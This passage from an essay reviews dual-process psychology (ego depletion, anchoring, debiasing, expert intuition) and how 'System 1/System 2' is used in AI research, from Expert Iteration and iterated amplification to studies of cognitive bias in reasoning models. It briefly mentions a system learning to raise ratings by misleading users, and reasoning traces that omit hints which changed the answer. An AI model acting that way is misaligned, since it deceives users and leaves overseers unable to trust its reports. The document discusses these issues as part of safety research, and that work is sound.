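The 2025 result is good evidence that long, demanding work makes people worse at controlling their responses. It doesn't validate the many experiments in which a few minutes of effort supposedly did the same, or show that a resource has run out. Baumeister himself reports that depleted people perform well again if the incentive is good enough, and he now thinks people conserve their energy before they exhaust it.

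### What is left of the book?

Most of the case for two kinds of thinking does not depend on priming or ego depletion. People still answer 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem, and they still judge how likely Tom W. is to study a subject by how well he fits the stereotype. The experiments in which mental load makes people less logical do not depend on ego depletion either, because they give people two tasks at once, while ego depletion concerns how people perform after a demanding task.

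Anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate, also survives. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, give the example of asking one group whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and another whether it costs more or less than $30,000. They would expect the two groups' later estimates of the average price to differ by about $35,000. Researchers have found large anchoring effects in courtrooms and property sales too. The book's claim that faint cues have large and dependable effects on behaviour has not held up, and neither has the claim that a short spell of self-control weakens the next one.

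Researchers also disagree about the size of the effects of nudges, the changes to how choices are presented that Thaler and Sunstein recommended. Mertens and colleagues (2022) estimated an average effect of d = 0.43 from more than 200 studies, but when Maier and colleagues corrected the same data for publication bias, the estimate fell to 0.04. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos compared trials in academic journals with 126 trials by two American nudge units. Nudges raised the share of people doing the desired thing by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

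### When to trust a first impression

Many readers concluded from the book that they should slow down. Kahneman had already worked with Gary Klein, a psychologist who admired expert intuition and had studied how fire commanders make decisions, to determine when this is unnecessary. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They argued that an intuition is skilled only if the environment contains reliable cues and the person has had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them.

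Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the cues they were using, some of which were new to the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses see many sick infants and soon learn which of them had an infection, so they can connect early signs with outcomes.

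Stock traders also get plenty of practice and feedback, but their work doesn't meet the first condition. If public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, other traders would already have bought it and pushed up the price. Slowing down would not help much either, because careful thought can't find a pattern that isn't there. Political experts who made long-range forecasts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, even though they had plenty of time to think.

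Experience can teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease and his intuitions kept coming true.

Confidence is not a reliable guide either. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Feedback from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about each new candidate. People therefore have to judge an intuition by where it came from, which is much harder than noticing a feeling of doubt.

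### Asking doctors to think again

Doctors have good intuitions about some illnesses and poor ones about others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal in most professions. A doctor may also encounter an unfamiliar disease that looks like a familiar one, which seems an ideal case for stopping to think.

Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, proposed that doctors learn cognitive forcing strategies, which are prompts to reconsider a diagnosis at set points. For example, after finding one fracture on an X-ray, a doctor deliberately looks for a second. Sherbino and colleagues tested such training in 2014 with 191 medical students on an emergency medicine rotation. Students who had learned the strategies did no better than those who had not on cases designed to mislead them.

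Asking doctors to be careful has not worked well either. In *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors* (2014), Norman and colleagues gave 20 written cases to 204 junior doctors in Canada. They told one year's group to work as quickly as possible without making mistakes, and the next year's group to be careful and reflective. The fast group took 69 seconds per case and got 44.5 percent right, while the careful group took 89 seconds and got 45.0 percent right. The groups came from different years, so this was not a randomised trial, but it would probably have shown a large benefit from the extra care if there had been one.

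More specific instructions have worked better. In a 2010 experiment by Mamede and colleagues with 36 junior doctors in the Netherlands, seeing one disease led the more experienced half to misdiagnose similar-looking cases afterwards. Their accuracy improved when they went back over those cases, listing the findings for and against their diagnosis and considering alternatives. Even so, a doctor who has never learned about a disease will not discover it by reflecting, and a general warning about bias doesn't show which diagnosis is wrong.

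### Training the first answer

Another approach is to improve people's intuitions so that they have less to correct. In *From bias to sound intuiting*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021) explained to people in a few sentences why the answer to the bat-and-ball problem is 5 cents rather than 10. They then tested these people with the two-response paradigm, allowing eight seconds for the first answer and adding a memory task.

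In the second study, training on three such problems raised the share of correct first answers from 8 to 54 percent, while the untrained group improved by 6 percentage points. Most people who benefited now got the answer right immediately, rather than correcting a wrong one.

They might only have learned to halve whatever number came to mind. To check, Boissin and colleagues used a problem in which a bat and two balls cost $2.60 and the bat costs $2 more than the two balls together. The tempting answer for the price of one ball is 60 cents, and halving it gives 30. If one ball costs x, however, the two balls cost 2x and the bat costs 2x + 2.00, so

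2x + (2x + 2.00) = 2.60
4x = 0.60
x = 0.15

Correct first answers to these problems rose by 23 points in the trained group and by 6 in the other. So at least some people had learned how the problem works. When 34 of the trained participants came back two months later, 40 percent of their first answers were right, down from 58 percent just after training but well above where they had started.

The training didn't help with other kinds of problem, including Frederick's question about machines and widgets. This fits what Kahneman and Klein say about skill, since people learned only the pattern they had practised. The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a short course will make people more rational in general. But such training could be useful wherever the same mistake keeps coming up, because people don't have to remember to stop and think.

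### Red teams and rationality workshops

Armies and intelligence agencies also want their staff to question first impressions. In red teaming, an organisation assigns people to look for weaknesses in its own plans. The US Army's *Red Team Handbook* includes the premortem, a technique Klein invented. The team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down why. In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tried it on 178 people assessing a university's plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than ordinary criticism did. Less confidence is useful if a plan is bad, but the experiment did not test whether people ended up with better plans.

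Intelligence analysts learn a more elaborate method called analysis of competing hypotheses. They list the possible explanations, mark each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. In a study of 50 analysts, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) compared those who had just learned the method with those who had not. The untrained analysts were slightly more accurate, which suggests that laborious, explicit reasoning does not guarantee a better answer. Averaging several analysts' judgments, by contrast, improved accuracy considerably.

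The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit in California that runs workshops on thinking and planning, teaches people to consult System 1 as well as correct it. One exercise, called Murphyjitsu, is a premortem for one person. Participants imagine that their plan has failed and notice how surprised they feel. If they aren't very surprised, they ask what probably went wrong, change the plan and imagine the new plan failing, repeating this until failure would shock them.

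Kahneman and Klein's conditions imply that this should work better for some plans than for others. Someone who has often promised to go running before work has learned what usually gets in the way. Someone starting a first company has no such experience, and may feel surprised at the thought of failure only because they have never seen it happen. CFAR followed up with its workshop participants about a year later and reported improvements, but it had no control group, so it could not tell how much of the change the workshop caused.

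CFAR's vocabulary is common on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, where some members have criticised it. In *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* (2019), Kaj Sotala objects to treating System 1 as the emotional, biased part of the mind and System 2 as the logical part. Sotala argues that deliberation consists largely of System 1 processes whose results pass through working memory. For example, a person multiplying 17 by 24 in their head recalls without effort that 4 times 7 is 28, then holds that result in working memory while doing the next step. If that is right, slow thinking depends on fast thinking at every step, and a person who has memorised a wrong multiplication table will get the wrong answer however carefully they work.

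## What does "System 2" mean when it is said of AI?

AI researchers have built systems that, like a person doing mental arithmetic, do slow work out of fast steps. Many of these researchers call the fast part System 1 and the slow part System 2. They use the terms in at least three ways:

| Where the terms appear | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Game-playing programs | A neural network that picks a move at once | A search through the moves that could follow |
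| Yoshua Bengio's research programme | What neural networks already did well by 2020 | Reasoning with concepts that people can put into words |
| Language models | Answering straight away | Writing out reasoning before answering |

### Search and imitation

The game-playing use is the most precise. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, started from the way people get better at board games. Players study positions slowly, which improves their intuitions, and better intuitions tell them which moves are worth studying. The method, called Expert Iteration, trains a neural network to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. Each round has four steps:

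1. The network plays against itself, which produces a set of positions.
2. In each position, a tree search simulates thousands of continuations to find a good move, using the network's guesses to decide where to look.
3. The network trains on the results until it can predict the search's choices without searching.
4. The improved network guides the search in the next round.

In the second step, the search repeatedly tries the move with the highest score:

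score = wins / tries + exploration bonus + 100 × p / (tries + 1)

The probability that the network gives to the move is p, and the exploration bonus favours moves that the search has rarely tried. Suppose p is 0.5. After one try the last term is 25, far more than the win rate, which can't exceed 1. After 999 tries the term is only 0.05, and the simulated games matter much more. So the network's intuition determines where the search begins, but the results of the simulated games can later outweigh it.

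The network's guidance helped far more than extra searching. A search guided by the network beat a plain search in 97 percent of games, even though consulting the network halved its speed. A plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56 percent of games against the original plain search. The program started with only the rules of Hex, but after training it won 75 percent of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move. Later networks could also beat the searches from earlier rounds without doing any searching.

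DeepMind independently developed the same method for AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without copying human games, and then used it for AlphaZero, which also played chess and shogi. Anthony and colleagues estimate that training AlphaGo Zero took about 100,000 times as much computation as training their own program.

These programs clearly have two kinds of process, which psychologists have not been able to establish about people. The network and the search are different algorithms, and a programmer can switch the search off and leave the network running. But the search runs on every position in the training set, whereas deliberation in the default-interventionist model steps in only when an intuition looks doubtful.

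### Amplification and distillation

Expert Iteration uses the rules of the game to determine who has won. Nothing comparable exists for a task like judging an economic policy. Developers can train a system on a substitute that is easier to measure, such as users' satisfaction ratings, but a capable system might learn to raise their ratings by misleading them.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way around this in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). He suggested keeping the loop but replacing the tree search with some other way of using a model many times to reach a better decision. In the version he later developed, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of the model and combines the answers, a step called amplification. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, which is called distillation, and the person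 starts the next round with copies of the improved model.

Ajeya Cotra's summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, uses the example of a personal assistant. A person first trains a model to do the job as they would. The person then has one copy of the model schedule a client's meetings, another order lunch and a third balance the budget, and a new model learns to do what the team did. The hope is that if the person and the copies all serve the client's interests, the new model will too, and be more capable than any of them.

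Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tried the loop on five toy problems. One involves a fixed way of shuffling 64 items. To find where an item ends up after eight shuffles, it is enough to find where it is after four, and then where an item starting there ends up after four more. A short program stood in for the person and split the questions this way. The models learned almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers. They needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training required tens of millions of correct answers. But the researchers already knew how to split these problems, and the experiments don't show whether people could do the same for a real policy question.

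The main worry is that errors will build up. Suppose a model is right about 99 percent of single shuffles and its mistakes are independent. Two shuffles require two right answers and 64 shuffles require 64, so

accuracy after 2 shuffles = 0.99² ≈ 0.98
accuracy after 64 shuffles = 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53

Christiano and colleagues saw accuracy fall slightly with each level of difficulty for this reason, although their models still learned the tasks. Independent mistakes are easier to deal with than shared ones, because asking several copies the same question will expose most of them. If every copy makes the same mistake and the person can't spot it, the next model will learn it as the right answer. In Go, the result of the game eventually provides a check on bad judgments, because even a badly played game has a winner. In a discussion under his post, Christiano agreed that this makes AlphaGo Zero "better-grounded"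 than his own scheme. In *Prize for probable problems*, he listed errors that amplification makes worse among the obstacles that might defeat it.

The errors could be about aims as well as facts. Cotra points out that both amplification and distillation have to preserve the person's intentions. Even a team of well-meaning copies might fail to do this, because a copy that solves one small piece of mathematics can't tell whether the whole project is harmful. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, is similarly concerned about using AI agents for safety research. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share mistakes, and the mistakes that survive will tend to be those human reviewers are worst at catching.

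### Bengio's missing abilities

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, used "System 2" for abilities that neural networks did not yet have. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) summarises his view that deep learning mostly did System 1 work, and that reasoning that combines steps in sequence would need explicit support in the network's design.

Anirudh Goyal and Bengio set out what that support might be in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020). An inductive bias is an assumption built into a learning system that favours some solutions over others. The most important assumption they proposed was that people can put into words most of the concepts they reason with consciously. Everything else, such as the details of how to move a hand, could stay in System 1. They expected a network built on such assumptions to learn faster and to generalise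 systematically, which means applying familiar concepts in new combinations.

Progress since then has supported part of this. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes dramatic improvements in mathematics, programming and scientific problem-solving from models that reason step by step. These models combine familiar steps to solve unfamiliar problems, which is much of what Bengio thought was missing, and they do it in words. But developers achieved this mainly by training ordinary language models to write more before answering, without adding a separate component for System 2, so the claim that networks would need a special design looks too strong. Success in mathematics is weaker evidence for the hope of faster learning, since these models have trained on far more text than any person could read.

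### Writing before answering

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Each token takes one pass through the network, and each pass takes in the question and everything written so far. For a three-token answer,

P(answer) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × P(t₃ | question, t₁, t₂)

A model that answers 17 times 24 immediately has to reach 408 in very few passes. If it first writes that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, later passes only have to add those two numbers. The extra tokens provide more computation and a place to store intermediate results.

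This makes a model's written notes somewhat like working memory, which Evans and Stanovich use to define Type 2 processing, but the notes don't fade, and a model can keep far more of them than a person can hold in mind. A more serious difference is that the same network produces the quick answer and every line of the slow one. Unlike Expert Iteration, a reasoning model has no second component to switch off. It is closer to Sotala's picture of deliberation as a series of fast steps.

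People switch between quick and slow thinking as a problem demands. In language models, training and settings largely determine how much reasoning takes place, as Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*. They treat a model with reasoning switched off as the counterpart of System 1. The same model would be System 2 for Roitman, who calls language models in general "System 2 machines" because they write token by token, and reserves "System 1" for models that return a decision in one or a few passes, as a spam filter does.

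The written reasoning doesn't always show how the model reached its answer, either. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) cites experiments in which hints changed reasoning models' answers, but the models mentioned the hints less than half the time. Similarly, Wason's participants gave logical-sounding reasons for picking the cards that the rule mentioned.

### Do language models make intuitive mistakes?

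Early language models made mistakes of this kind. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, tested several models on problems in the style of the CRT and on questions containing a false detail that people tend to overlook. GPT-3 made much the same mistakes as people, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly avoided them.

This improvement came before reasoning models existed, so the training used for them can't have caused it. Better training can improve a model's first answer too, as it did for people with the bat-and-ball problem.

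Kraishan tested more directly whether extra reasoning reduces bias. The study used 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases. Every scenario had two versions that differed only in something that shouldn't affect the decision, such as an irrelevant number. The models answered on a numbered scale, ten times per version, and Kraishan calculated

bias = k × (average with the manipulation − average without it) / (n − 1)

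where n is the number of options and k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. If the irrelevant number moves the average answer from 4 to 6 on an 11-point scale, the score is 2/10, or 0.2.

Kraishan tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen in 12,350 calls, comparing each reasoning model with a sibling that answered without reasoning, or with the same model with reasoning switched off. In all four families, the reasoning version was slightly more biased, counting shifts in either direction. The average difference was 0.031, with a 95 percent interval from −0.010 to 0.074, so it could easily be due to chance.

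Kraishan also set limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens on the reasoning, and recorded how many tokens the models used. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed within its limits but averaged only 437, 575 and 620 tokens. GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the limit, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded it. No model became reliably less biased as it wrote more. But the limits hardly changed the amount of reasoning for three of the four models, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a really large increase.

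The results for the separate biases were odder:

| Bias | What people tend to do | Average score | Reliable across scenarios? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Move estimates towards an irrelevant number | +0.16 | Yes |
| Availability | Judge likelihood by what comes easily to mind | −0.04 | No |
| Escalation of commitment | Stick with a failing plan they have invested in | −0.07 | No |
| Confirmation | Favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.14 | No |
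| Framing | Choose differently when gains are described as losses | −0.34 | Yes |
| Loss aversion | Give losses more weight than equal gains | −0.59 | No |

Only anchoring went in the human direction, so it is the only one of the six biases that tests whether "System 2" reasoning corrects human-like intuitive errors. It was as strong with the most reasoning as with none, which is a clear failure, but the result rests on five scenarios. The negative scores are harder to interpret. Kraishan suggests that the loss-aversion result is expected from a model that just compares average payoffs, and it isn't obvious that this counts as a bias.

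Asking the models to restate every number in the question reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average. With so few scenarios, the reduction might be due to chance.

### When reasoning helps and when it doesn't

There is some evidence that reasoning reduces framing effects. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on eight biases. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output avoided the framing bias in 87 percent of cases, compared with 60 percent for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. The paper found no comparable gains on the other biases. For anchoring, the figures were 73 and 72 percent.

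One of their examples suggests why framing might be different. A patient has to choose between a surgeon with an 11 percent mortality rate and one with an 83 percent success rate. Writing out a single subtraction makes the rates comparable, by showing that the first surgeon succeeds 89 percent of the time. No equally simple calculation removes the influence of an irrelevant number. However, the two Qwen models had also been trained differently, so the extra tokens may not fully explain the result.

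Gong and colleagues found that more reasoning can lower a model's score. On a test of what characters in a story believe about each other's beliefs, OpenAI's o3 scored 84 percent at the lowest reasoning setting and 69 percent at the highest. Part of the drop may be an artefact of the researchers' usual cap of 2,048 output tokens, which could have cut off some long attempts before they reached an answer. When they instead stopped a small Qwen model's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score on the same test rose from 48 to 71 percent.

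Halimeh and colleagues studied models that operate a computer for someone. They had 3,600 agents, running on six models, choose between two products in each of six categories in a simulated online grocery store. In some versions of the store, one product was already selected, which they call a Type 1 nudge because it works without reflection. In others, one product was labeled as having the highest customer satisfaction, which they call a Type 2 nudge because the shopper has to consider the information. Without a nudge, agents chose the target product about half the time.

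| Nudge | Chose the target, no reasoning | Chose the target, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

On average, reasoning made the agents less likely to accept the preselected product and slightly more likely to follow the label, but the effects differed greatly between models. With reasoning on, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 48 percent of the time, down from 84 percent, so the nudge had almost no effect. Reasoning raised the rate at which GPT-5.4-mini followed the label from 91 percent to 99 percent.

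Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning changes which influences work on an agent but doesn't make it more robust overall. This may be too harsh. A preselected box is no evidence of the tomatoes' quality, but customer satisfaction is, and an agent with no other instructions has good reason to consider it. The result would be more worrying if the agents had followed the label against their user's stated preferences, but the experiment did not test this.

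### Questions the models may have seen before

Psychologists can usually find people who have never seen the bat-and-ball problem, but it is much harder to find a language model that wasn't trained on it, because the problem and its solution appear in a bestselling book and all over the internet. A model that answers 5 cents may be recalling the answer, and if it can do that immediately, switching on its reasoning will make no difference. Familiar questions can therefore understate both a model's biases and the benefit of reasoning.

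Changing the numbers helps, but a model may still have learned to solve only that type of puzzle, as people did after bat-and-ball training. Kraishan's scenarios came from a published collection, so they may have been in some of the models' training data. That data certainly included a great deal about cognitive biases, and the models might have learned to favor answers that avoid the textbook error, although nobody has shown that this explains the negative scores.

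Before the shopping experiment, Halimeh and colleagues asked the same six models to count how often a letter occurs in various words, including some made-up ones that no model could have memorised. Switching on reasoning raised accuracy from 80.3 to 99.3 percent, and most of the improvement came from the made-up words.
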